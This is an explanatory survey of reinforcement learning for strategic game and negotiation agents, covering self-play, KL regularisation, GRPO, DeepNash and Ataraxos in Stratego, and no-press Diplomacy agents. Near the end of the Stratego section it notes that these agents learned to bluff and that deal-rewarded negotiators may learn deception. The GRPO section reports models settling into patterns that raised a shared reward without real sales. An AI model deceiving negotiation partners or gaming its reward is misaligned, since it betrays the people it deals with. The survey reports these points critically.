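# Games for training agents that negotiate and strategise: Diplomacy, Stratego, CaSiNo and deal-making tasks compared

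## What changes when several agents learn in the same game

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared setting where each agent's results depend on what the others do. Researchers have long trained agents on games because games have fixed rules and a score. In chess, Go and poker, agents that practised against themselves overtook the best human players. Later work moved to games in which a player must also guess at hidden information or strike bargains. In Stratego, a two-player board game, neither side can see the ranks of the other's pieces. In Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of a map and rarely get far without allies. Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo are small bargaining tasks in which two parties divide a few items that each may value differently.

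### The parts of a training environment

An agent's training environment consists of the rules, observations, permitted actions, rewards and other players. For example, in the version of Deal or No Deal built for *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024), two players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player observes the pool, its own private point values and the messages so far. It can send a message or submit a secret proposal for the items it wants. The first proposal ends the conversation, the other player submits its own proposal, and the game ends. If the proposals are compatible, each player's reward is the point value of its share, at most 10; otherwise both get zero.

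In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action, after which the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is often zero until the game ends. The agent's policy gives the probability π(a|o) of choosing each action a after observation o. Training uses past games to adjust the policy so that the total reward per game rises. When the reward arrives only at the end, it is hard to tell which of many moves led to it. Other agents make this harder because, as *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) explains, when an agent's score improves, it is hard to tell whether its own policy got better or another agent's behaviour changed.

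Somebody also has to fill the other seats. The designer can put in a frozen opponent, whose policy does not change while the agent trains, or a separate agent that learns at the same time. The designer can also use self-play, in which the agent plays copies of itself, so its opponents change as it does. (Usage varies: Maisonhaute and colleagues record a looser sense in which the players merely share a learning algorithm, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, count play against past versions too.)

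Only some of the games have dialogue, and Stratego has none. Diplomacy has a no-press form, without messages, and a full-press form, with free-form private messages. Deal or No Deal players bargain in free text, as do the language models that negotiate over prices and contracts. CaSiNo is a set of conversations between people, so using it as a training environment requires a simulated partner to answer the agent. Only some text games for language models involve dialogue, since a model can type its move in a card game without talking to anyone.

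### Zero-sum and mixed-motive games

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a mixed-motive game, players can gain together but also compete over the gains. Deal or No Deal can be either, depending on the scoring. Liao and colleagues set the first player's reward to X + λY and the second player's to Y + λX, where X and Y are the point values of the two players' shares. With λ = −1, each player wants only to beat the other, and the game is zero-sum. With λ = 1, the players share one goal. The original rules correspond to λ = 0, which makes the game mixed-motive because the players want different items but both get nothing if they cannot agree.

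Players in multiplayer games can also shift between cooperating and competing over the course of a game. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a conquest game in which each player negotiates privately while racing towards a secret objective. No deal is binding, so alliances form and dissolve as players' interests change.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own. If uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies, then uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative policy πᵢ′. An equilibrium need not be good for the players. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects serve two years each if both lie and seven years each if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor serves one year and the liar eight. Confessing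 saves a suspect one year whatever the other does, so at equilibrium both confess and serve seven years.

### Why self-play can solve two-player zero-sum games

Suppose policies p and q form a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, and the first player earns v on average. By the definition of equilibrium, the second player cannot raise its average payoff by switching from q to another policy. Since its payoff is the negative of the first player's, the switch cannot push the first player's average below v. An agent that plays p therefore earns at least v on average against any opponent. If the game favours neither side, the agent at least breaks even on average.

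In a two-player zero-sum game, it does not matter that a self-play agent has only ever played itself. If training converges, it converges to an equilibrium, and any equilibrium will do in such a game, as Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) note in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that self-play can solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and a large enough model. The learning algorithm must also be suitable. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that simple self-play can cycle between strategies when players hold hidden information, as they do in Stratego.

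Without the zero-sum condition, the second player's payoff no longer determines the first player's, so the argument fails. A partner can switch to a policy that earns it no more than before and still ruin the result for everyone. The argument also fails with more than two players, even when the total number of points is fixed, because points the first player loses can go to a third player instead of the second. Diplomacy has seven players and depends on alliances, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it for both reasons. In games with cooperation, according to Bakhtin and colleagues, even unlimited computing power does not ensure that self-play without human data finds a policy that works with people.

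### Two drivers on one road

The simplest case is two drivers who approach each other and must each keep to the left or to the right. Both get a reward of 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they crash. If the first keeps left with probability p and the second with probability q, the expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Its slope in p is 2q − 1, so the first driver gains by keeping left more often whenever the second keeps left more than half the time. In self-play p and q are equal, so training amplifies any small initial preference for one side. A run that starts at 0.52 ends with both drivers always on the left, a run that starts at 0.48 ends with both always on the right, and both runs reach the maximum reward of 1.

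Cross-play is a test in which agents from separate training runs, or agents and people, play together. When drivers from different runs are paired, two left-keepers still score 1, but a left-keeper and a right-keeper crash every time, which can't be predicted from their training scores. If half the runs settled on each side, random pairs from different runs score about 0.5 on average, the same as if each driver chose a side by tossing a coin.

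Lerer and Peysakhovich found the same split in a richer simulation. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Each saw only its own neighbourhood. Across 20 training runs two conventions appeared, driving on the left and driving on the right. An agent did well with the agents it had trained with but worse among nine from a run with the other convention. When the researchers added a term to the training objective that favoured matching observed moves from the target group, 20 observations were enough for the agent to adopt that group's convention, though far too few to teach it to drive by imitation alone.

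Some conventions can also be better than others. In another of their games, two agents could pick up plants for 1 point or catch a stag for 5 points each, but only if they reached it together. Agents trained in the ordinary way did not learn to hunt together in any run, because early in training the other agent doesn't turn up and hunting alone earns nothing.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured cross-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents from one self-play method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners, but 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. The agents had developed private codes. For example, one agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint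 to mean "play your second card". The researchers then trained each agent with partners for whom the colours had been randomly relabelled, so that no code could depend on an arbitrary choice of colour. That raised the cross-play average to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged.

Hanabi is purely cooperative, so these figures probably overstate the problem in games where players also compete. Self-play can also succeed despite the lack of a guarantee. Liao and colleagues found that it improved a language model's bargaining with people under both cooperative and mixed-motive scoring. But the same mechanism can produce agents that fail with human partners in Diplomacy. When the convention is a language, it can also produce language drift, in which an agent's messages depart from ordinary human language.

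### A frozen opponent and one that learns

When an opponent's policy is fixed, an agent can treat the opponent as part of the environment and face an ordinary single-player problem. If the opponent chooses each action b with probability π₂(b), then an agent that takes action a can expect a reward of Σ π₂(b)·u(a, b), summed over b, and this value stays the same throughout training. If the opponent also learns, π₂ changes from one update to the next, so an action that was once the best may become a poor one. This is called non-stationarity. In an example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, the best reply to a player who always chooses rock is always paper, but only until that player adjusts. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that these changes follow from the other player's own learning, so an agent cannot average them away like random noise.

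If an agent treats the other learning agents as fixed, its training may never converge, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, although the method often works acceptably in practice.

Freezing the opponent avoids the moving target, but the agent can overfit to that opponent. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter language model at Deal or No Deal against a frozen partner, and much of what it learned was specific to that partner. The model reached agreement in 89.7% of games with its training partner, but in only 59.6% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had not trained with, and 56.3% with a copy of itself. The drop varied considerably by partner, and with GLM-5.2, also new to it, the model still reached agreement in 79.4% of games.

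The team also trained two models together, each with its own reward. They reached agreement with each other 97.4% of the time, and with the two outside models between 92.7% and 98.4% of the time. With copies of themselves, they reached agreement only about 71% of the time, which suggests that they too had learned habits that suited their training partner.

Training both sides at once is also fragile. To stabilise it, the researchers mixed in older versions of each opponent and updated the two sides at different rates. When they trained without either measure in a simulated telesales task, the seller's reward began to decay after about 25 updates, its messages shrank to repetitive templates, and the team stopped the run at update 39 of 90. Because they removed both measures together, the test does not show which one matters.

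### The KL penalty

One way to steer training towards a convention that people already use is to charge the agent for leaving it. A KL penalty is a cost for moving a policy π away from a reference policy π_ref. The agent then maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / π_ref(a)].

The sum runs over actions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the two policies match and large when π often takes actions that π_ref rarely takes. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Researchers often call the reference policy an anchor policy when they have trained it to imitate people.

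In the driving game, the penalty makes keeping right score higher than keeping left. Suppose the anchor keeps right 95% of the time, as local drivers do. A policy that always keeps right has a divergence of log(1/0.95), about 0.05, and one that always keeps left has a divergence of log(1/0.05), about 3. With β = 0.1, two drivers who both keep right score 0.995 each after the penalty, and two who both keep left score 0.70 each. The left-hand convention is still stable, because a driver whose partner keeps left does better to keep left too than to crash. The penalty therefore helps most when training also starts from the anchor, which is already past the tipping point towards keeping right. Bakhtin and colleagues used a penalty of this kind in Diplomacy to keep their agent's play compatible with human play.

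The choice of reference model matters as much as the size of the penalty for departing from it. Wang and colleagues tied each of their two models to its own starting version, with β = 0.02, which limits drift from that version whether or not it was human-like. Some researchers drop the penalty altogether. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a study of language models learning mathematics, argues that the penalty is unnecessary when a fixed rule checks the answers, because the rule stays accurate however unusual the model's text becomes. That is a fair argument for mathematics, but in a negotiation the partner still has to understand the messages, even if a rule can score the deal just as reliably.

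### The group-relative policy gradient

Training a language model requires a learning rule that handles long strings of text and a single score at the end. A policy gradient method makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. The advantage is the difference between the result and the expectation. Older methods such as PPO estimate the expectation with a second neural network, often about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs less computing power because it replaces the second network with the average result of several attempts at the same prompt.

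In its simplest form, for G attempts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's mean reward:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G.

If a model plays one bargaining scenario four times and earns 0, 4, 6 and 10 points, the mean is 5, so the advantages are −5, −1, +1 and +5. Training makes every token (word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in the 10-point game more likely and every token it wrote in the 0-point game less likely, with smaller changes for the other two. If all four attempts earn the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

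The original version also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* recommends leaving that out because it gives extra weight to prompts on which the results barely differ. For example, after the division, the best attempt in the bargaining group above has an advantage of 1.39. In a group that earned 5, 5, 5 and 6, the best attempt has a larger advantage, 1.73, even though it earned only one point more than the others.

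When two models learn from the same conversation, the transcript contains both sides' words, but each model should learn only from its own. Wang and colleagues therefore masked out the partner's tokens and computed a separate group mean for each role. In their telesales task, 89.6% of simulated customers agreed to a follow-up contact in at least one of three calls when the roles had separate rewards and separate groups. The share fell to 78.8% when both roles went into one group, and to 38.0% when seller and customer shared a single reward, because the two models settled into patterns that raised the shared score without real sales.

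Even with correct bookkeeping, the group mean is a rough baseline in a game. One attempt at a scenario can score higher than another because the agent bargained better or because its partner happened to give way, and the formula credits the agent either way. More attempts per scenario average out some of that luck. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, while Wang and colleagues, who had to play out a whole conversation for each attempt, used four.

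## Stratego: two players, hidden pieces and no talk

Stratego is a two-player zero-sum game, so self-play can in principle solve it. Yet for decades the best programs barely reached human amateur level. The hidden pieces make a Nash equilibrium too large to compute directly, and simple self-play tends to cycle around it without converging.

### Forty secret pieces a side

Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a 10-by-10 board. The opponent can see where the pieces stand but not what they are. The players take turns moving one piece. Most pieces move one square at a time, though the eight Scouts can cross any number of empty squares in a straight line, and the Flag and the six Bombs never move. A piece that moves onto an enemy piece starts a battle, which reveals both. The lower-ranked piece leaves the board, or both do if their ranks are equal. The Spy is the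 weakest piece that can move, but it captures the Marshal, the strongest, if the Spy attacks first. Only a Miner can remove a Bomb. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or by leaving the opponent with no legal move.

An agent's reward is usually 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it arrives only at the end, often after hundreds of moves. During the game, the agent must infer the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces from how they move. A piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, and one that retreats from a known Colonel probably ranks below it.

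Each player can arrange their 40 pieces in about 1.4 × 10³³ distinct ways. This is 40! divided by the number of ways to rearrange identical pieces, such as Scouts or Bombs, among themselves. In Texas hold'em poker, a player's two hidden cards can form only 1,326 different hands, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*.

The difference matters because of how poker programs search. A chess program can evaluate a move by looking ahead from the current position. In poker, the value of a bet also depends on how often the player would have made the same bet with other cards, because the opponent uses the bet to infer what the player holds. A bluff works only if the player also bets with strong hands. The successful poker programs therefore account for every hand the players could hold, given what everyone at the table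 has seen, and the computation grows with the number of hands. This is manageable with 1,326 poker hands, but no computer could store even one number for each of Stratego's 10³³ arrangements.

### How two learners circle

Matching pennies is the smallest game that shows why simple self-play can go wrong. Two players each put down a coin. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time.

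Suppose instead that each player keeps switching to the best reply to the other's last policy. If the second player always shows heads, the first switches to heads. The second then switches to tails, the first follows, and the second goes back to heads. After these four switches, they are where they started. Every switch was an improvement when the player made it, but neither player has become harder to beat. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem in rock-paper-scissors, where a learner can't work up from the worst strategy to the best because no such ranking exists.

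Smaller steps do not cure this. Let x be the first player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let y be the same for the second player. The first player's expected reward is xy and the second's is −xy. If both move a step of size s in the direction that raises their own reward, then

x becomes x + sy, and y becomes y − sx.

The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. Each update multiplies the squared distance from it, x² + y², by 1 + s², so the two policies spiral slowly outwards. Their average over many laps stays close to the equilibrium, so some algorithms play the average of all their past policies. But with neural networks, this requires either storing every past version or training another network to approximate the average, which introduces errors.

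Regularisation, of which the KL penalty is one form, can stop the spiral. If the reference is to toss the coin, a simple version charges the players τx²/2 and τy²/2, which is close to a KL penalty when x and y are small. The updates become

x + s(y − τx) and y − s(x + τy),

and each now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − sτ)² + s². With s = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 1.5% per update, whereas without the penalty it would grow by 0.5%. With s = 0.5 and the same penalty, it grows again, by about 3%. The spiral turns inwards only if s is below 2τ/(1 + τ²), so a weak penalty works only with small steps.

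In this game, a penalty for departing from random play does no harm, because tossing the coin is already the equilibrium. In Stratego, the same penalty would make learning converge to the wrong policy, because a player who moves at random loses.

### DeepNash moves the reference policy

DeepNash was the first program to play Stratego at the level of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes its training method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, which keeps the strength of the penalty fixed and repeatedly replaces the reference policy. The method cycles through three operations.

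It begins by transforming the reward. If a player takes action a and the opponent takes action b, the player's new reward is

r − η log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] + η log[π′(b)/π′_ref(b)],

where r is the original reward, π and π_ref are the player's policy and reference policy, and π′ and π′_ref are the opponent's. The player pays for choosing an action more often than its reference does, and also collects whatever the opponent pays. The modified game is therefore still zero-sum.

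The players then learn in this modified game. An action's probability changes at the rate

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) · [Q(a) − Σ π(c)Q(c)],

where Q(a) is the expected reward of action a and the sum over all actions c is the policy's average reward. Better-than-average actions become more common. Without the transformation, this rule can circle just as the coin players did. With it, there is one fixed point, at which the policies stop changing, and their distance from that point shrinks exponentially. A larger η makes learning settle faster but leaves the fixed point closer to the reference.

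Finally, the fixed point becomes the new reference policy, and the process repeats. The sequence of fixed points provably converges to the equilibrium of the original game.

Perolat and colleagues illustrated this with matching pennies, starting both references at 99.9% heads with η = 0.2. Learning settled with the first player choosing heads 89.6% of the time and the second 26.3%. With those as the new references, the same calculation gives about 47% and 39%, and one more round gives about 48% and 50%.

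The proof covers the exact procedure, but DeepNash approximated it with a deep neural network. Nobody could check directly how close the result came to equilibrium, because that requires finding the best possible counter-strategy, which is intractable in Stratego. The network also gave every legal move some small probability, including blunders, and a patient opponent could wait for one by shuffling pieces back and forth. So the researchers removed the least likely moves late in training and again during play.

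DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs, none of which it had trained against. In April 2022 it also won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, an online games platform, and reached third place in both the 2022 and the all-time rankings.

DeepNash could bluff. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which it chased a known Colonel with an unrevealed Scout, one of its weakest pieces. The human player mistook the Scout for the Marshal, brought up the Spy to ambush it, and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash had lost a Major and a Colonel, but most of the opponent's strong pieces had been revealed while its own remained hidden. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and won.

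The Gravon result was weaker evidence than the ranking suggests. According to Sokota and colleagues, who built the rival program Ataraxos, most strong players had left the site by then, and the final ranking for 2022 listed only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

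### Ataraxos weakens the penalty and shrinks the steps

Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that researchers at four American universities developed Ataraxos and published their work in *Nature* on 30 September 2026. Like DeepNash, Ataraxos learned only from self-play. But its reference policy for moves never changed. That policy chooses a movable piece at random, then one of that piece's legal moves at random. Instead of updating it, Sokota and colleagues gradually weakened the pull towards it.

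After n rounds of training, the coefficient on the penalty was 0.05/n^0.3, so it fell from 0.05 to about 0.002 over roughly 42,000 rounds. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update step, fell from 0.0001 to 0.000005. Early in training, the penalty was strong enough to damp the cycles even with large steps. By the end, it was too weak to distort the play much, but the steps were small enough that it still damped the cycles. The two have to fall together because, as in the coin game, lowering τ without lowering s would start the spiral again.

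When the researchers weakened the penalty too slowly, the agent's play stayed underdeveloped. Weakening it too fast produced quick improvement at first, but the agent's play lost variety, which left the agent little capacity to keep learning and often made it easy to exploit.

A setup network arranges the pieces square by square, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word. A move network then plays the game from that arrangement, and the results of the games train both networks. When random setups replaced the learned ones in a single test run, improvement levelled off. Random setups are weak, and training on them also led the move network to predict its opponents' pieces incorrectly.

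The move network learned only from the quarter of moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative. This filtering reduced the training data, which made each round about 2.5 times faster. It also made the agent learn more from each game and finish stronger, though the researchers could not fully explain why.

After the other two networks had finished training, the team trained a belief network on their games. It receives what one player can see and predicts the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time. The simulator records the identity of every piece, so the correct answers are already available for training. The trained network can then generate complete arrangements that fit the play so far, in proportion to how likely they are.

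**One more update before each move.** This is how Ataraxos searches without enumerating 10³³ arrangements. If it has 20 legal moves, it draws about 50 possible arrangements from the belief network and tries every move in each of them, for 1,000 trials in all. The move network plays both sides until each trial is 40 moves long and then estimates the result. Averaging these estimates gives each legal move a value q, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The agent then chooses its move from a new policy, proportional to

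[exp(q) · ρ^0.002 · π^0.02]^(1/0.022),

where ρ is the probability of the move under the random reference policy and π is its probability under the move network. This is the same kind of damped update as in training, applied to one decision. For example, if ρ and π treat two moves alike but one has a value 0.05 higher, the new policy chooses it about 91% of the time.

Search improved the agent's play only when the exponent on π was included. The move network had an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 2095 without search and 2218 with it. When the researchers removed the exponent, the rating with search fell to 1733, because the search exploited quirks of the move network that other opponents did not share. Replacing the belief network with guesses that assumed random play lowered the rating much less, to 2148.

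### Results against people and in other games

The main test was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent over 600 weeks ranked first. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. The series lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer earned extra money for each win or draw. He knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the team's archive of the games, three-time world champion Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for the program.

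This design addresses most of the objections to the Gravon test, but it involved only one opponent. Ataraxos then played 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship against a range of players with different styles. It won 38 and lost 2.

Training cost less than $8,000. The main run used 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors for a week and about 163 million games, and training the belief network took another four days on four more processors. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, based partly on a DeepNash researcher's recollection of how long training took. DeepNash also needed about 5.5 billion games, so faster hardware and software explain only part of the saving. DeepMind told the team that DeepNash's code no longer works, so the two programs have never played each other.

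The team used the same approach in three other games. In Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces a side, the networks without search beat three of the four top-ranked players in 50-game series. The closest series was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. Ataraxos with search beat him again by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws, even though he had already had 50 games to study its setups.

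*Dou dizhu* is a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, faces two cooperating peasants. Ataraxos averaged 0.199 points a deal against PerfectDou, previously the best program, with each program taking both roles. Search helped most when Ataraxos played the peasants, which suggests search improved the peasants' coordination.

In Hanabi, Ataraxos set new records for games with two to five players. In two-player games, it averaged 24.65 out of 25, and 77.5% of its games were perfect. In five-player games, having every player use search raised the share of perfect games from 26.8% to 58.1%. But every player was a copy of the same agent, and Hu and colleagues' cross-play tests showed that such scores are a poor guide to how well an agent plays with unfamiliar partners.

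In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) found that an even simpler method works in Generals.io, an online war game in which each player sees only the area around its own territory. They trained an agent by playing it only against its current self, with a reward for winning and a bonus for keeping its choices varied. After a week of training on four processors, it beat the two strongest human players, 189–67 and 32–18. Early in training, the agent played at random and almost never found the enemy base when it was at full distance, so the researchers first placed the two bases close together.

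### What a dialogue agent could learn from this

DeepNash and Ataraxos learned to bluff because it helped them win, though nobody rewarded them for deception itself. Training may likewise favour misleading statements that get a bargaining agent a better deal, if the agent has private information and its reward depends only on the deal. Bluffing is good play in Stratego, but a negotiator that people are meant to trust needs some further rule or penalty against deception.

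The belief network has a fairly direct counterpart in bargaining. A simulator that assigns each side's private values can also provide the correct answers for training an agent to infer those values from the conversation. But the agent learns to read the partners it trained with and may misread others. Ataraxos could tolerate some error in its guesses, since much cruder ones made it only modestly worse, but a negotiator that misreads what a person wants may offer the wrong trade and lose the deal.

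The lesson about stable learning is probably the most useful. Matching the size of the updates to the strength of the penalty could plausibly fix the kind of instability that Wang and colleagues saw when they trained two language models together. It would not guarantee a good result in a mixed-motive game, though, and it would have to work with far less experience. The Ataraxos simulator was built to process around 10 million board updates a second, and no comparably fast and accurate simulator exists for a person's side of a conversation.

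Stratego offers no practice in language or in making agreements, because every action is a move from one square to another. The official rules let players agree on a draw, but Perolat and colleagues left that option out of training. Conversation would add little anyway, because any statement that helped the speaker if believed would hurt the listener, who should therefore ignore it. Zewe suggests business negotiations as a possible application of Ataraxos. Negotiators hide information from each other, as Stratego players do, but they can also make deals that benefit both sides, and Stratego doesn't reward an agent for finding such deals.

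Stratego also doesn't reward an agent for fitting in with people. Human players noticed that Ataraxos often hid its Flag in a back corner, which they consider hard to defend, and that it stalled and pestered them when it was losing, which some found rude. None of this hurt it, because a Stratego opponent cannot respond by refusing to cooperate.

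## Diplomacy without messages: learning to play alongside people

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe at the start of the twentieth century. It has no dice, and everyone sees the whole board, so a player's results depend on what the other six do. Since players need allies, the no-press form, in which they can't send messages, tests whether an agent can cooperate with people without the added difficulty of language.

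### The rules

The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each power starts with three or four centres and one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre. A player who gains 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. The surviving players can also agree to a draw.

Each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, convoy an army across water. All units are equally strong and a province has room for only one, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender. An attacker with one supporter outnumbers a lone defender two to one and dislodges it. A unit can support any other unit, including another power's, if it could itself move to the province that unit is entering or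 holding. A dislodged unit must retreat or leave the board.

Units move twice a year, in spring and fall. In winter, each power takes ownership of the centres its units occupy, then builds or disbands units to match its number of centres. It can build new units only in its original home centres.

Most of the experiments below use sum-of-squares scoring for drawn or unfinished games. A player with Cᵢ centres gets Cᵢ² / (C₁² + … + C₇²). If four survivors hold 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, they score about 44%, 31%, 20% and 5%. The seven scores add up to 100%, so equally good players average a seventh, or 14.3%.

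Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) work through a supported attack in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. France orders its army in Paris to move to Burgundy, which is empty, and Germany orders its army in Munich to do the same. The two are equally strong, so both stay where they are. If France also orders its army in Marseille to support the move from Paris, it has two units to Germany's one and takes Burgundy. Italy can prevent this by attacking Marseille from Piedmont. Even a failed attack cuts Marseille's support, so the armies in Paris and Munich block each other as before.

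Germany could not have kept France out of Burgundy without Italy, but nothing obliges Italy to help. If Italy secretly orders its unit elsewhere, Germany finds out only when France is already in Burgundy. Allies also always have a reason to turn on each other, since only one power can reach 18 centres. Such a betrayal, which players call a stab, works best against an ally who was trusting enough to leave a border undefended.

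Without messages, players can still signal through their orders. Supporting a neighbour's unit that nobody is attacking achieves nothing tactically but shows goodwill. A player can also suggest a move by ordering support for it before the other power has agreed to make it. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, measured how well people coordinate this way. Between 14% and 15% of people's support orders went to another power's unit, both in games with private messages and in games with no messages. Of those supports, 23.6% made the difference between success and failure in games with messages, compared with only 7.7% in games without them.

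### From copying people to searching for an equilibrium

A unit has 26 valid orders on average and a player may control up to 17, so there are often more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders for a player in a turn. For decades the best programs relied on hand-written rules. DipNet, a neural network built by Paquette and colleagues, outperformed them by learning to imitate people from a collection of 156,468 human games. Given the correct orders for a player's earlier units, it predicted the next unit's order correctly 61.3% of the time.

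The researchers then trained DipNet further by self-play, with rewards for gaining centres and for the final result. The new version won 14.0% of its games against six copies of the original, while the original won only 6.2% against six copies of the new version. But the new version cooperated less effectively. In games among seven copies of the same agent, the share of support orders that went to other powers rose from 7.4% to 9.1%, but the share of those supports that made a difference fell from 10.2% to 5.3%.

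Anthony and colleagues, at DeepMind, got more from self-play by using best response policy iteration. For each decision, their program samples candidate orders for one player and likely orders for the other six. It tries every candidate against the same sampled orders, uses a value network to evaluate the resulting positions, and picks the candidate with the best average. The networks learn to imitate these choices, and the process repeats. In the version the researchers judged strongest, players respond to randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents, not only the latest, to avoid cycling through the same strategies as players do in matching pennies. One such agent playing against six DipNets scored 19.4%, while one DipNet playing against six such agents scored 0.8%.

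SearchBot, introduced in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), moved the calculation into the game itself. It starts with a network that imitates above-average human players. On each turn, it takes the most likely sets of orders for each of the seven players from this network and uses regret matching to look for an equilibrium among them. It simulates the turn hundreds or thousands of times, updating the regret for each set of orders after each simulation. This regret is the running total of how much better or worse those orders would have done than the player's current policy. Each player then chooses among the sets of orders with positive regret, in proportion to the size of that regret. The simulation assumes that all players follow the imitation network after the current turn.

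In 116 anonymous games on the popular site webDiplomacy, SearchBot scored 26.6% and ranked 17th of 901 players. Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play alone against six copies of one program and look for weaknesses. The two players averaged 39.1% against DipNets but only 5.7% against SearchBots. Regret matching is not guaranteed to find a Nash equilibrium in a seven-player game. It probably worked well partly because the candidate orders and the assumed future play both came from human games.

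### Self-play from scratch

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, without human data. DORA starts with randomly initialised networks and plays only itself. One network proposes orders and another estimates what each position is worth to each player. Regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, and both networks learn from it. Random exploration would almost never find a useful plan among 10²⁰ possibilities, so DORA also takes plans that already look good, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and keeps a change if it improves the result.

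In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, this was enough for superhuman play. In 26 games against top human players, DORA won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the much harder side. But an opponent that the researchers trained specifically to exploit DORA won more than 85% of the time, so it was still far from a perfect equilibrium.

With seven players, an agent's score depended on which agents it played with. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, below an equal share, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORAs from two separate training runs also did badly with each other. One scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% in the reverse match. The team also trained an agent that started from human play. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, but only 3.2% among six DORAs.

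Almost every agent did badly as the outsider, which suggests that each training run had settled on its own conventions. If general skill explained these scores, the stronger agent should have done well in both directions. Diplomacy leaves plenty of room for such conventions. For example, when two allies each have a unit next to an enemy province with one defender, they take it only if one attacks and the other supports exactly that attack. They fail if both attack or both offer support. Either division of roles is an equilibrium, just as driving on the left and driving on the right both are.

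DORA had moved far from human habits. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that it predicted only 29.1% of the orders in a set of human games. The agent that had started from human play predicted 37.8%, so starting from human play did not keep the agent close to it during training.

### piKL

A network that only imitates people plays like them but worse, because it copies their mistakes and does not plan ahead as good players do. Jacob and colleagues combined imitation with planning in an algorithm called piKL. Let anchor(a) be the probability that the imitation policy gives to action a, and let Q(a) be the action's expected score. piKL looks for the policy π that maximises

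Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a)/anchor(a)].

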